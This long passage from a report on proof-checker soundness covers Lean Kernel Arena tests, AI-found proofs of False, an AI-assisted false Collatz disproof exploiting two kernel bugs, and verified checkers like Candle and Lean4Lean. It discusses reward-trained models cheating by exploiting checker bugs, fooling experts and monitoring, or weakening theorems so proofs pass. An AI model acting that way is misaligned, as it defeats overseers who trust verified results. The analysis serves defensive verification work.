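A reviewer could easily have missed this, because the rule is correct and the test for bits is visible in the code. Comparing cvc5 with other solvers might not have helped much, because cvc5 was one of the first general-purpose solvers to handle finite fields directly. But cvc5 also has an older finite-field solver that works differently, and comparing the two on this equation would probably have exposed the bug. STORM's approach of choosing values first would probably have exposed it too, because any equation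 built to be true for w₀ = 2 and w₁ = 0 has a solution.

People eventually found the bug because they were testing a program that relied on cvc5, which is how nearly all soundness bugs in solvers were found before 2019.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

There are fewer ways to test proof checkers than solvers. A random change to a valid proof usually produces nonsense that any checker will reject, so people mostly design invalid proofs by hand or with a model's help. Breitner set up a public collection of such tests for Lean and discusses it with people who write checkers in *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026).

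Each test is a text file containing a proof that Lean has already exported, so a checker doesn't have to parse Lean source code or run metaprograms. The checker accepts the file, rejects it, or declines the test if it uses a feature the checker doesn't support. Breitner left out attacks on the rest of the system, such as changing files on disk, to keep the question simple.

The tests come in three groups. Checkers should reject the invalid proofs and accept the valid ones, while either answer is fine for a set of corner cases. The Arena then ranks the checkers by:

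1. how many invalid proofs they wrongly accept
2. how many valid proofs they wrongly reject
3. how quickly they check Mathlib, with those that can't finish it ranked below those that can
4. how many tests they decline.

This order suits a program that must be sound. A fast checker that accepts one false proof ranks below a slow one that accepts none. Declining is only a small disadvantage for a checker, so its author has no reason to make it guess.

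The Arena had five checkers in February 2026, and seven kernels and 133 tests in March. At the end of November, Lean's list had 36 checkers, including ones written in COBOL, TeX and assembly language. It also had 277 tests, made up of 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases.

Lean's official kernel rejects all 97 invalid proofs. Nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one, and six of those accept the same one. Some checkers avoid mistakes partly by giving no verdict on some proofs. Breitner's own small kernel accepts no invalid proofs but declines 21 of them.

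The corner cases exist because no separate document specifies exactly what a Lean checker should accept. In January, for example, nanoda accepted a "theorem" whose statement wasn't a proposition. The official kernel rejects such theorems, although nobody can use them to prove False. Breitner thought that checkers should probably agree on such points, since they had little else to guide them, and nanoda's developer added the check within half an hour. A patch to the official kernel can therefore change what counts as correct, at least in minor ways.

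The 97 invalid proofs are useful and easy to use for somebody reviewing a kernel patch. The test suite is only an 8.4 MB download, and a patch that removes an important check has a fair chance of failing at least one test. Just writing the first tests uncovered problems in nanoda and lean4lean, another separately maintained checker. But the suite covers only mistakes that somebody has thought of. In February, Breitner wrote that the three complete kernels could pass every test, but in July people found several ways to prove False in one of them.

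The Arena also covers only kernels. If a function has both a logical definition and a compiled version, developers need to compare the two. When Lean 4.33.0 gave floating-point numbers a logical definition, the developers checked it against the compiled version on cases from Berkeley TestFloat, according to the Lean Language Reference. They also rewrote the function that converts decimal numbers and ran it on more than five million tests. This testing can work well if the cases include extreme values. Tests on ordinary positions would have missed the string-slicing bug that Trail of Bits found, which appeared only at an extremely distant position.

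### Asking an AI model to prove False

A more direct approach is to tell an AI model to break the checker. In a post from March 2026, Stérin reported doing this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model had tips from experts and ran for about 72 hours. It found ten proofs of False:

| Checker | Proofs of False |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| nanoda | 2 |
| lean4lean | 1 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |

These results are unusually easy to trust because anyone can run the proofs through the checkers. It doesn't matter how the model came up with them or whether its explanations make sense.

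The table can't be used to rank the systems, because the tips for Rocq were more precise than the others. A model that knows roughly where to look has much less to search, so Rocq might have done better, and Lean worse, if the tips had been equally good. Expert knowledge probably accounted for part of the model's success, but the experiment can't show how much.

According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel's C++ code and probably shares some of its bugs. The model found a proof of False in lean4lean but none in the official kernel, so rewriting a kernel in another language can apparently introduce new errors while keeping some old ones. Comparing the two kernels could expose the new errors but not the shared ones.

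In March, 72 hours of work by a strong model with expert help found no soundness bugs in the official kernel. Four months later, people using newer models found several, and the March search had presumably missed at least some of them. The later searches may have succeeded because of better models, better ideas about where to look or more computing time.

### What a clean run says about a new patch

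One accepted proof of False is enough to reject a patch, or at least to delay it until somebody finds the cause. A clean run is much harder to interpret, because its value depends on whether the tests could have caught a mistake in the patch.

After Copilot and Bjørner's divisibility patch, two of Z3's arithmetic solvers agreed on 350 generated formulas. If the patch had contained an error that made the solvers disagree on one such formula in a hundred, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 350 independent tries would have been 0.99³⁵⁰, or about 3%, so an error that common is unlikely. If the error affected one formula in a thousand, the chance would have been 0.999³⁵⁰, or about 70%, so the test would usually have missed it.

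Running more formulas helps with this, and computers can run millions. But the calculation applies only to formulas like the generated ones. If the generator never divides by zero, the tests don't cover division by zero, however long they run. ET's limits are clearer because it tests formulas systematically. If it tries every formula its grammar allows up to a certain size and finds no disagreement, the maintainer knows that the solvers agree on all of them. The solvers could still disagree on a larger formula, or agree on a wrong answer.

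Maintainers can learn more by testing the versions before and after the patch. If only the new version accepts an invalid proof, the patch is almost certainly involved. They can also break the new code on purpose, for example by deleting the exception for zero in Copilot's remainder rule, and see whether any test fails.

A very low error rate offers little protection against an attacker, who doesn't choose proofs at random and needs the verifier to accept only one false proof. The closest published test of this situation is a deliberate search like Stérin's, and its result depends heavily on the model used. A maintainer who merges a kernel patch after such a search finds no false proofs should plan to repeat the search when a stronger model comes out, since attackers will be able to use that model too.

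## Running several independent proof checkers

A bad kernel patch does less damage if a second, separately written checker also has to accept every proof. In his March 2026 post *Who Watches the Provers?*, de Moura argued that several kernels make Lean much harder to attack, because an attacker would have to defeat all of them at once. His example was a 2022 arithmetic bug that nanoda had caught. Paulson seems to have overlooked this bug when he wrote that he knew of no such case.

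Running a second checker takes more computing time and causes some extra false alarms, since a valid proof now fails if either checker wrongly rejects it.

In July 2026, a false proof got past both Lean's kernel and nanoda.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no "sorry", the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

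On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it as issue #14576. The error was unrelated to the Collatz conjecture.

The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, which the kernel checks with the help of a simpler type it generates. De Moura explains that some "phantom" parameters, which don't appear in the type's data, disappeared from the generated type, so the kernel never checked them. Lean's front end does check them, so an ordinary definition could not have triggered the bug, but a metaprogram could have by sending the definition straight to the kernel.

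Nanoda checked the phantom parameters, but older versions had an unrelated bug in their handling of projections. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. The part that Lean's kernel never examined contained an expression that older versions of nanoda wrongly accepted.

Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Either explanation is worrying. If the model found both bugs by itself, having to find two unrelated bugs is less of an obstacle than it used to be. If it had seen the report, it only needed to find the other bug.

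De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the disproof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. The current version of nanoda did reject the proof. But this requirement is demanding, because a checker's fixed bugs are public. An attacker with one new bug in Lean's kernel may be able to combine it with an old, published bug in the second checker, then look for someone who hasn't updated.

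The choice of second checker also mattered. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code, so using it to double-check Lean's kernel gave no extra protection against this bug.

Selsam's search with OpenAI's cybersecurity model led to six more patches within days. Nanoda caught all of these mistakes, which is much better evidence for de Moura's argument than the Collatz case. The developers then made nanoda a default part of comparator.live, the online version of comparator, and began tracking new nanoda versions daily.

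### Reviewing a kernel fix in a hurry

Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements. The Lean Language Reference dates version 4.32.2, which includes the fix, to the same day as the report. The hurry was reasonable because a working exploit had been public for three days and people were discussing it on social media.

A reviewer in this situation can run the exploit on the patched kernel in moments, but the patch may stop this exploit and not others like it. During the review, Arthur Adjedj raised a related case that the fix didn't cover, in which a parameter changes within a definition. Nobody is known to have proved False this way, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* lets a checker either accept or reject the example. The developers then wrote a second patch, which makes the kernel check that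 the parameters of a nested type really behave as parameters.

It also helped that the first fix mainly added a check. A patch that only adds a check can't make the kernel accept a proof it previously rejected. The patch may fail to close the hole, or it may make the kernel reject valid proofs, but rechecking Mathlib would usually expose the second problem. So a quick review followed by a slower one seems defensible.

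Other fixes are riskier to rush. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a soundness bug that was still in version 4.33.0, released after the July fixes. The bug came from the kernel's cache of expressions it had found to be equal, and the developers had to replace the whole cache. A mistake in the replacement could have created new ways to prove False, so for a patch like this, a reviewer learns much less from confirming that the old exploit now fails.

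Few people can review a proof kernel at such short notice. Breitner had started a period of leave that month but kept working on Lean. If he had been unavailable on July 28, the other developers might have had to choose between leaving the hole open and releasing a fix without his review.

A second checker can make a fix less urgent. People already running the current version of nanoda were safe from Kumar's proof, so they could have waited another day for a more carefully reviewed fix. But this works only if the second checker doesn't have the same bug, and the developers may not know whether it does until somebody tests it.

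### Why separately written programs fail together

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such versions fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile defense problem. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs.

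Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed, far more often than if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. The students had written their programs separately, but they tended to go wrong on the same difficult cases.

Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose one checker wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 bad proofs and another wrongly accepts 1 in 500. If these failures are independent, the chance that a bad proof gets past both is:

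1/1,000 × 1/500 = 1/500,000

Now suppose that there is also a shared cause, such as an unclear rule that both programmers misunderstood, and that it makes both checkers accept 1 bad proof in 10,000. The chance that both fail becomes about:

1/10,000 + 1/500,000 = 51/500,000, or about 1 in 9,800

The shared cause now accounts for 50 of every 51 joint failures. A third checker would help very little if its author had misunderstood the same rule. Removing the shared cause, for example by writing the rule down clearly, would help much more.

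Lean's checkers could easily make the same mistakes. They have no separate specification, so their developers often have to consult the official kernel. They must all handle nested inductive types, which are difficult to implement correctly. Some checkers also share code. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a version of nanoda with a shortcut for comparing proofs. Running sonanoda helps test the shortcut but provides little independent checking of nanoda.

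The Arena's results for individual false proofs roughly show how much the checkers overlap. The table covers three of these proofs: the reduced version of Kumar's proof (Lean Kernel Arena, *Test "nested-unused-param"*), the proof that exploits the faulty cache, and one that Selsam generated with OpenAI's internal models (Lean Kernel Arena, *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"*).

| Checker | Kumar's proof, reduced | Faulty cache | Selsam's proof |
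|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, version 4.28.0 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Official kernel, after the fixes | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| nanoda, recent version | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| lean4lean, recent version | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| rpylean | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| nyaya | Crashes | Accepts | Rejects |
| mini | Declines | Declines | Rejects |

Rpylean and nyaya accept the same false proof as the old official kernel. Kernels that independently work out the relevant rules reject it, so rpylean and nyaya probably follow the official kernel's method for that step. Someone using version 4.28.0 with rpylean as a second checker would have caught only two of the three false proofs.

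These results can't supply the probabilities for a calculation like the one above. People added many of the tests because a particular kernel had failed them, and developers can fix their checkers once a test is public. The table does show that checkers sometimes fail the same test, and that a second checker can still catch most of the errors in a small set.

A more serious limitation of the calculation is that attackers don't pick false proofs at random. If an attacker knows of a bug in each of the two checkers and can write a single proof that exploits both, the attack succeeds every time, however rarely the bugs show up in ordinary use.

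Some bugs are hard to combine. The bug in Lean's kernel was easy to combine with another because it left a place that the kernel never checked, where an attacker could put an exploit for a different checker. With a different bug, the two exploits might have interfered with each other. Each extra kernel still makes an attacker's search harder, but nobody can work out how much harder by multiplying the kernels' failure rates.

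### Are AI-written checkers independent?

Coding agents have made it easier to write more checkers. Lean's listing includes one fully agent-written kernel, vow-lean-kernel. Claude Code wrote it in Vow, a new programming language that Paulo Matos is developing for agents. Its compiler and runtime differ from those of the official kernel and nanoda, so a compiler bug that affects either of those is unlikely to affect it.

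The description in Lean's listing calls it "sound-by-construction on what it accepts". The results on the same page contradict this:

| Type of test | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 invalid proofs | 84 | 2 | 11 |
| 150 valid proofs | 116 | 1 | 33 |

The kernel accepted two false proofs out of 97, which is a fairly good result for a program that no person wrote. It also rejects the three false proofs in the earlier table, all of which version 4.28.0 of the official kernel accepted. But the tests are public and, according to its description, the kernel passes the Arena's whole tutorial set, so the agent may well have worked with the tests while writing it. Rejecting these known false proofs is therefore weaker evidence than rejecting new ones.

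vow-lean-kernel often runs out of time on large proofs, so it can't provide an independent check of them. It timed out on Mathlib and, in the Arena, on Lean's core library, although according to its description it accepts everything in that library.

This checker could still catch an honest mistake in a patch to the official kernel if the affected proof was small enough. It offers less protection against an attacker, because the two false proofs it accepts are listed publicly. Someone with a new bug in the official kernel would already know where this checker is weak.

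It is harder to tell whether two kernels were designed independently than whether they share code. AI models have probably been trained on the public kernels, and an agent that is unsure about a rule may copy what the official kernel does, including its mistakes. Two agents running the same model may also misunderstand the same rule. Song's experiment with AI reviewers is only weak evidence on this, because the reviewers looked for planted errors rather than writing kernels. Repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI models in place of students would provide better evidence.

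People share sources too, which is how lean4lean got the official kernel's bug. The sources used to write a checker are therefore a better guide to its independence than whether a person or an agent wrote it.

Lean now includes AI-written checkers. De Moura reports that version 4.35.0 added a command, "lake check", that exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox. Its "paranoid" option uses the official kernel, a variant of it that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, and four others: nanoda, lean4lean and the newer con-leche and con-ron. Claude wrote con-leche in Lean under Breitner's close supervision, and Breitner then used AI to translate it into Rust as con-ron.

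The six checks fall into roughly three families. The official kernel and its variant share their code, and some of lean4lean's code comes from the official kernel. Con-leche and con-ron use the same algorithm. Nanoda has no close relative among the six.

Con-leche and con-ron are deliberately similar. A proof covers their shared algorithm, as the next section explains, so the main remaining danger for con-leche is a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime. Con-ron relies on Rust's compiler and runtime instead, and de Moura thinks it very unlikely that the same bug exists in both. Two checkers with nearly identical logic can therefore still be useful together for catching compiler bugs.

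### A $256 wager on fooling the experts

Max and Thomas, who both work with tools for proving software correct, disagree about whether human experts would notice a false proof that gets past the software. They have bet $256 on it, payable to the winner's choice of charity. Max wins if all of this happens within a year of their announcing the bet:

- Somebody publishes a flawed Lean proof written by AI, and the proof passes comparator.
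- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it on Lean's online forum.
- It still takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover the flaw.

The flaw can be an exploited bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement of the theorem.

Companies train AI models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing a task, and Lean proofs make good tasks because a computer can check them. Max argues that this kind of training keeps producing models that cheat, and he sees no reason why Lean would be an exception. He thinks a model that learned to get past both the kernel and the company's monitoring would probably be good at fooling people too. He also wonders whether OpenAI found all its Lean bugs by looking for them, or found some because a model was cheating.

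Breitner's experience so far is more reassuring. In December 2026, he wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions, only publicity stunts that made it look as if one had. Max agrees that Kumar's disproof doesn't support his side much. He describes it as a playful part of a company launch, and says that anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating.

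Thomas writes and reviews metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative. He also expects more soundness bugs and expects AI models to exploit some of them. But he thinks experts would discover the problem within two days, because an exploit that gets past the kernel tends to look wrong when examined in other ways. For example, if someone writes out the malformed definition from Kumar's proof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Trying to inspect the definition in the editor also produces an error. A programmer could run the first test automatically on every definition in a proof.

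Thomas adds that interfering with Lean usually takes unusual commands, which people can often find with a text search. If they suspect the kernel, they can load the exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it without running any of the attacker's code.

Size worries him most. An expert can read a short proof closely, but AI models can produce 100 million lines, and a small exploit could be anywhere among them. Even running the checks on a huge proof can take time to arrange. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer quickly ran out of memory, and the attempt succeeded only after Anthropic gave access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

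Thomas also admits that he has thought less about theorems with the wrong statement, and this may be Max's best chance. Extra kernels don't help, because the proof is valid. Xena gives a short example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that statement, so the mistake would be noticed. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof could succeed without anyone noticing the mistake.

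Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made such a mistake on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the answer is 0. Karazoupis used this to write a statement that looks like Goldbach's conjecture for even numbers from 6 upwards, but can be proved by taking both primes to be 3 every time. For the number 20, 3 + 3 − 20 comes out as 0, just as it would if 3 + 3 equalled 20. All six kernel checks on comparator.live correctly accepted the proof, because the statement is true.

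An experienced Lean user would probably notice this trick in well under 48 hours, because the statement is short and subtraction is a well-known trap. Trying the number 20 also exposes it. Longer statements are harder to check. Axiom Math's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, spread across an AI-written library of more than 250,000 lines. In November 2026, the Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. There was no sign that these definitions were wrong, and Axiom's success in proving the statement is good evidence that they are right. But two days might not be enough to find an error hidden in definitions like these.

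Thomas's confidence seems justified for a famous conjecture with a short statement, because many people will check the trusted copy that comparator uses. Max's prediction seems much more plausible for a specialized result that depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, although such a result may not attract two experts.

The terms of the bet slightly favor Thomas, because Max would lose if a false proof fooled everyone for the whole year.

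## Proving the checker itself correct

A proof that a checker is correct can cover every input, while tests cover only the inputs somebody tried, and a second checker may have the same bug as the first. If a proof kernel comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs, its maintainers can require every patch to keep that proof working, whether the patch comes from a coding agent, a stranger or the kernel's author.

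Candle, a copy of HOL Light, is the most complete example for a proof assistant. MetaRocq and Lean4Lean are similar efforts for Rocq and Lean, which have more complicated logics. Both efforts still have gaps.

### What the theorem says

The proof needs a definition of the logic to compare the program with. Carneiro's Lean4Lean defines typing and equality in Lean with 13 rules, leaving out inductive types. One rule lets you replace a function call with the function's body after filling in the argument. The definition can be short because it doesn't have to be efficient. It treats 1,000 as zero followed by 1,000 "add one" steps, while the real kernel stores a binary number.

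The theorem then relates the program to the definition. For a checker, the main claim is:

if the checker accepts a proof of φ, then φ follows from the rules of the logic

Soundness has to hold for every input, including hostile ones. It doesn't require the checker to accept valid proofs, so a checker that rejected everything would be sound.

So far the correctness theorem covers only the checker's source code, so a compiler bug could still make the running program accept something false. A verified compiler comes with a theorem that the machine code behaves as the source code allows. Combining the two theorems extends the correctness result to the machine code. CakeML is a programming language with a precise mathematical definition and a compiler that its developers proved correct in the proof assistant HOL4. According to the CakeML project, the compiler uses eight intermediate languages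 and produces code for six types of processor.

*A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* (2017) describes a checker for limits on rounding errors, written in both Coq (now called Rocq) and HOL4. The developers used CakeML to turn the HOL4 version into a verified program, which took about 90 minutes to compile. They compiled the Coq version with the ordinary OCaml compiler, so users of that version have to trust the compiler.

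Even a complete proof about the source code of Lean's kernel would not have ruled out a bug that Lean 4.34.0 fixed. The bug was in Lean's runtime, which uses a 32-bit counter to count the references to each object in memory. According to the Lean release notes, an attacker could make the counter wrap around on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The kernel would then use memory that the runtime had already freed, and the attacker could turn this into a proof of False.

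### Gödel's limit

A proof that the kernel can never accept False would be better still, but a system can't prove this about itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a computer can list.

The argument uses a sentence G that amounts to "T does not prove G".

1. Suppose T proved G. T could confirm by calculation that this proof exists, and so would also prove that G is false. A consistent T therefore doesn't prove G.
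2. T can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves "if T is consistent, then G".
3. If T also proved that it is consistent, it would prove G, which step 1 rules out.

If someone used Lean to prove that a kernel accepts every valid Lean proof and never accepts a proof of False, it would follow that no valid proof of False exists. That would be a proof in Lean of Lean's own consistency. It wouldn't be very reassuring, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent.

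The theorem doesn't prevent Lean from proving that a kernel follows Lean's rules. This weaker result would still be very useful, because the Lean kernel bugs of 2026 were mistakes in the program, not contradictions in the logic.

To prove that the logic is consistent as well, people either add an assumption or work in a stronger system. Carneiro's earlier work showed that Lean is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent after adding any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that their existence can't be proved in standard set theory. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) notes that nobody should expect to construct a model of HOL, the logic of HOL Light, inside HOL without adding an axiom.

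A strong proof assistant can verify a checker without extra assumptions if the checker's logic is weak enough. *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) describes how Barras and Werner used Coq in 1997 to verify a small proof assistant for the Calculus of Constructions, a simpler logic without inductive types. They also proved that computation in that logic always stops, which MetaRocq has to assume for Rocq.

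### Candle

Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025), in *Candle*, prove that every fact the proof assistant exports is valid in higher-order logic. Their theorem covers the whole program, down to the machine code that runs. Kumar also published the false Collatz disproof, and his company uses Candle.

Like HOL Light, Candle has an LCF design, so only the kernel can create theorems. *Developments in Formal Proofs* mentions a way around this in HOL Light. OCaml let programs change a string after creating it, so a program could edit a theorem to state something the kernel had not proved.

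Candle's developers first proved that each kernel function returns a valid theorem when it receives valid ones. They then proved that code outside the kernel can only pass theorems along unchanged. User code may examine a theorem or give it to a kernel function, but Candle refuses to run code that tries to construct one directly.

Users also type in new code while Candle is running, and Candle compiles it with the CakeML compiler. The developers had to prove only that this interactive part never reaches a state in which the language doesn't define what happens next, not that it does everything a user might want. They then needed only a few lines to apply the compiler's theorem and get a result about machine code.

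The theorem's guarantee is also limited to a special output channel that the kernel controls, because users can make Candle print any text, including text that looks like a theorem, and can replace the code that formats formulas. The kernel's own printer writes each theorem to that channel in a form that is hard to read but unambiguous. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains that users must call a particular function to print a theorem this way, and that the function's output normally appears along with everything else. Anyone who reads only Candle's usual formatted output is relying on code that the theorem doesn't cover.

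Candle loads much of HOL Light's basic library, and most proofs that use tactics work without changes. CakeML lists the help system, the theorem database and an automatic prover called metis among the missing parts. Some OCaml features are missing too, so users may have to rewrite some of their proof-search programs.

The developers have also added a fast way to do calculations inside the logic and proved it correct. This removes the main drawback of Bauer's idea of moving computation into the kernel, because reviewers don't have to trust the extra code as long as the definition of the logic stays the same.

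### MetaRocq

*Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) describes an effort to verify a realistic type checker for Coq's full logic, using Coq itself. The project, now called MetaRocq, has a definition of the logic, proofs about how it behaves, and a type checker that is correct and complete. Completeness means the checker accepts everything the definition allows, so a patch that made it reject valid input would also break the proof.

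The checker may have to compute with two types to decide whether they are equal. MetaRocq's developers assume that these computations always stop, a property called normalization. For a logic like Rocq's, normalization implies consistency, so by Gödel's theorem Rocq can't prove normalization unless Rocq is inconsistent. According to Carneiro, the developers also take for granted the test for whether a recursive function terminates, a test that has been a source of soundness bugs.

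Carneiro reports that the verified checker can't yet check Rocq's standard library because it lacks two Rocq features. One is eta-conversion, the rule that a function f equals the function that takes x and returns f(x). The other is template polymorphism, which lets people reuse a type at different universe levels. Work on eta-conversion is under way.

Work on MetaRocq's proofs has already exposed a bug in Rocq. The bug concerned whether a result still holds after you remove a variable it never mentions, which sounds obvious but is hard to prove.

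The project also verified erasure, the step that removes types and proofs from a program before it runs. Erasure is the central step in turning Rocq programs into ordinary code, but users still have to trust the remaining steps, including the compiler.

### Lean4Lean and the unfinished part

Carneiro worked in the opposite order, first writing a complete checker that people could use on real Lean projects and then starting to prove it correct. The checker verifies all of Mathlib and its dependencies in about 59 minutes on a single thread, compared with about 45 minutes for the official kernel.

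He has proved that four central functions meet their specifications. They compare two expressions, work out an expression's type, and simplify expressions in two ways. Because the functions call one another and Lean's type theory allows some computations that never end, the checker limits the number of nested calls and reports an error if they exceed the limit. A limit of 1,000 is enough for Mathlib.

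The proof covers only checks made against a fixed set of earlier declarations. It doesn't yet cover adding a declaration, which a kernel has to do each time it accepts a theorem. Its treatment of projections and inductive types is also unfinished. Lean4Lean's code handles inductive types, but as of late 2026 Carneiro hadn't completed the definition of what that code should do.

This gap is serious because the kernel bug behind the false Collatz disproof was in this part, and Lean4Lean shared that bug. In September, the official kernel and nanoda both accepted a false proof because of a different bug, which Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean did not have. That bug involved projections, so Lean4Lean's correctness proof may not be why it lacked the bug.

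The work has also exposed an error in Carneiro's 2019 thesis, which claimed to prove that if an expression has two types, Lean's rules make those types equal. Carneiro found a mistake in one of the supporting lemmas, so the claim is now a conjecture, though he still believes it. The consistency argument can avoid relying on the claim, but the proof that the checker is correct needs some form of it.

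The best evidence for the method is a soundness bug that Carneiro found because he couldn't finish a proof. Lean can take a shortcut when a function doesn't use its argument. It checks for this using a number stored with each expression, which is zero if the expression uses no variables from outside. The number has 20 bits, so a deeply nested expression could make it overflow. Lean detected the overflow and printed an error, but then continued with the default value, zero. A similar error affected universe levels. With 2²⁴ nested operations, about 16.8 million, Carneiro could make Lean treat two different levels as equal, which gives a contradiction.

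Lean's developers fixed the bug by making the program crash on overflow, but Lean's logic still describes the stored number as having 20 bits. To get around this, Carneiro's proof assumes that the number is always right, which he calls unsound because Lean can prove otherwise. He explains that the program can never reach the counterexamples, but anything follows from a false assumption, so a reader has to judge whether the proof uses this one harmlessly.

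Breitner and Claude's newer Lean checker, con-leche, has a proof that its algorithm is correct. That proof applies to the Rust version, con-ron, only if the translation is faithful. Breitner's preprocessor, which builds inductive types from simpler ones, could simplify the part that Lean4Lean hasn't finished. According to the Lean release notes, the preprocessor also catches both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the kernel's faulty cache.

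### Verified certificate checkers

A checker for SAT certificates is easier to verify because the logic it checks is so simple. Gödel's theorem does not prevent HOL4 from proving the checker correct, since HOL4's logic is much stronger than propositional logic.

Tan, Heule and Myreen built cake_lpr, a checker covered in CakeML papers from 2021 and 2023. It accepts LRAT certificates and an extended format with a stronger rule. When a solution violates a new clause, DRAT's rule repairs it by switching one variable. The stronger rule can switch several at once, which can make certificates much shorter. A theorem covering the checker's machine code guarantees that if cake_lpr reports a formula unsatisfiable, the formula in the user's file has no solution.

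Later papers on the list cover verified checkers for other problems, such as estimating how many solutions a formula has (2024) and coloring graphs (2026). None of the titles describes a checker for the proofs of a general SMT solver such as cvc5.

Some checkers are verified except for the code that reads their input. *Dandelion* (2022) describes one that checks approximations of functions such as sine. CakeML produced a verified program for the checker's most computationally intensive calculations, but an unverified parser reads that program's input. If a patch made the parser misread a number, the program could run its check correctly on a different problem from the one in the input.

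| Checker | What its developers proved | What they assume or haven't finished | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle | Everything on the kernel's output channel follows from HOL's rules, down to the machine code. | Concluding that HOL's rules are sound requires an assumption stronger than HOL. | HOL4, the definition of HOL, the C code that delivers the output, the operating system and the processor |
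| MetaRocq | The checker accepts exactly what the defined logic allows. | They assume normalization and a correct termination test. Two features of Rocq are missing. | Rocq, the definition of the logic, and the tools that produce and run the final program |
| Lean4Lean | Four central functions are correct for a fixed set of declarations. | Inductive types, projections, adding declarations and some facts about typing are unfinished. One assumption is false in Lean's logic. | Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime, and the definition of the logic |
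| cake_lpr | An "unsatisfiable" verdict is correct for the formula in the file, down to the machine code. | Nothing stronger than HOL4's own logic. | HOL4, the definition of the file format, the operating system and the processor |

### Accepting a patch because of its proof

Suppose an agent writes a faster version of the Lean4Lean function that decides whether another function ignores its argument. The patch could go through these steps:

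1. The agent changes the code. The next build fails, because the existing proof is about the old version.
2. The same agent or another one repairs the proof. If the new code is wrong, it shouldn't be able to. But an agent may also fail to find a proof for correct code.
3. A separate checker accepts the repaired proof. The patched checker shouldn't be the only judge, because a bug in it could make it accept a false proof of its own correctness.
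4. A person confirms that the theorem still has the same meaning and depends on the same assumptions.

CakeML's developers already work in a similar way. According to CakeML, a tool generates the program for Candle's kernel from functions in HOL4, along with theorems that connect the two. When one of those functions changes, the developers can rerun the tool to get new code and theorems. A log from CakeML's automatic tests records a failure at the compiler's proofs, so a broken proof shows up much like a failed test.

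In the fourth step, a maintainer could catch an agent that had made the proof succeed by weakening the theorem or adding an assumption. Lean's axiom list and comparator can help with this, but people would still have to read:

- the definition of the logic, if the patch changes it
- the theorem and every definition it uses, including the one that relates the kernel's data to the logic
- any new assumptions
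- any instruction that makes the compiled program differ from the one in the proof
- code outside the proof, such as parsers and build scripts.

The fourth item on this list is easy to miss. Lean's implemented_by option replaces a function with another version when the program runs. Carneiro points out that the compiled behavior can then be completely unrelated to the definition the kernel checks. A patch could leave the proved function unchanged and use this option to run different code.

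If the theorem covers the whole checker, nobody has to read the new kernel code or the repaired proof to be confident that the patch is sound. The maintainer should still recheck Mathlib, since a checker that satisfies the theorem may still be very slow or reject valid proofs.

A theorem that covers only part of the kernel can miss an error in how the parts work together, as the faulty cache in Lean's kernel shows. If the kernel had found that A equals B and that B equals C, the cache let it accept that A equals C without another test. That result was correct, but the kernel's own test might have rejected it if the kernel had compared A and C first. An attacker could use this inconsistency to make the kernel generate a faulty rule for an inductive type. A theorem that every accepted equality is correct, like the one for Lean4Lean's comparison function, would still have held. Carneiro describes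 a cache of the same type in Lean4Lean.

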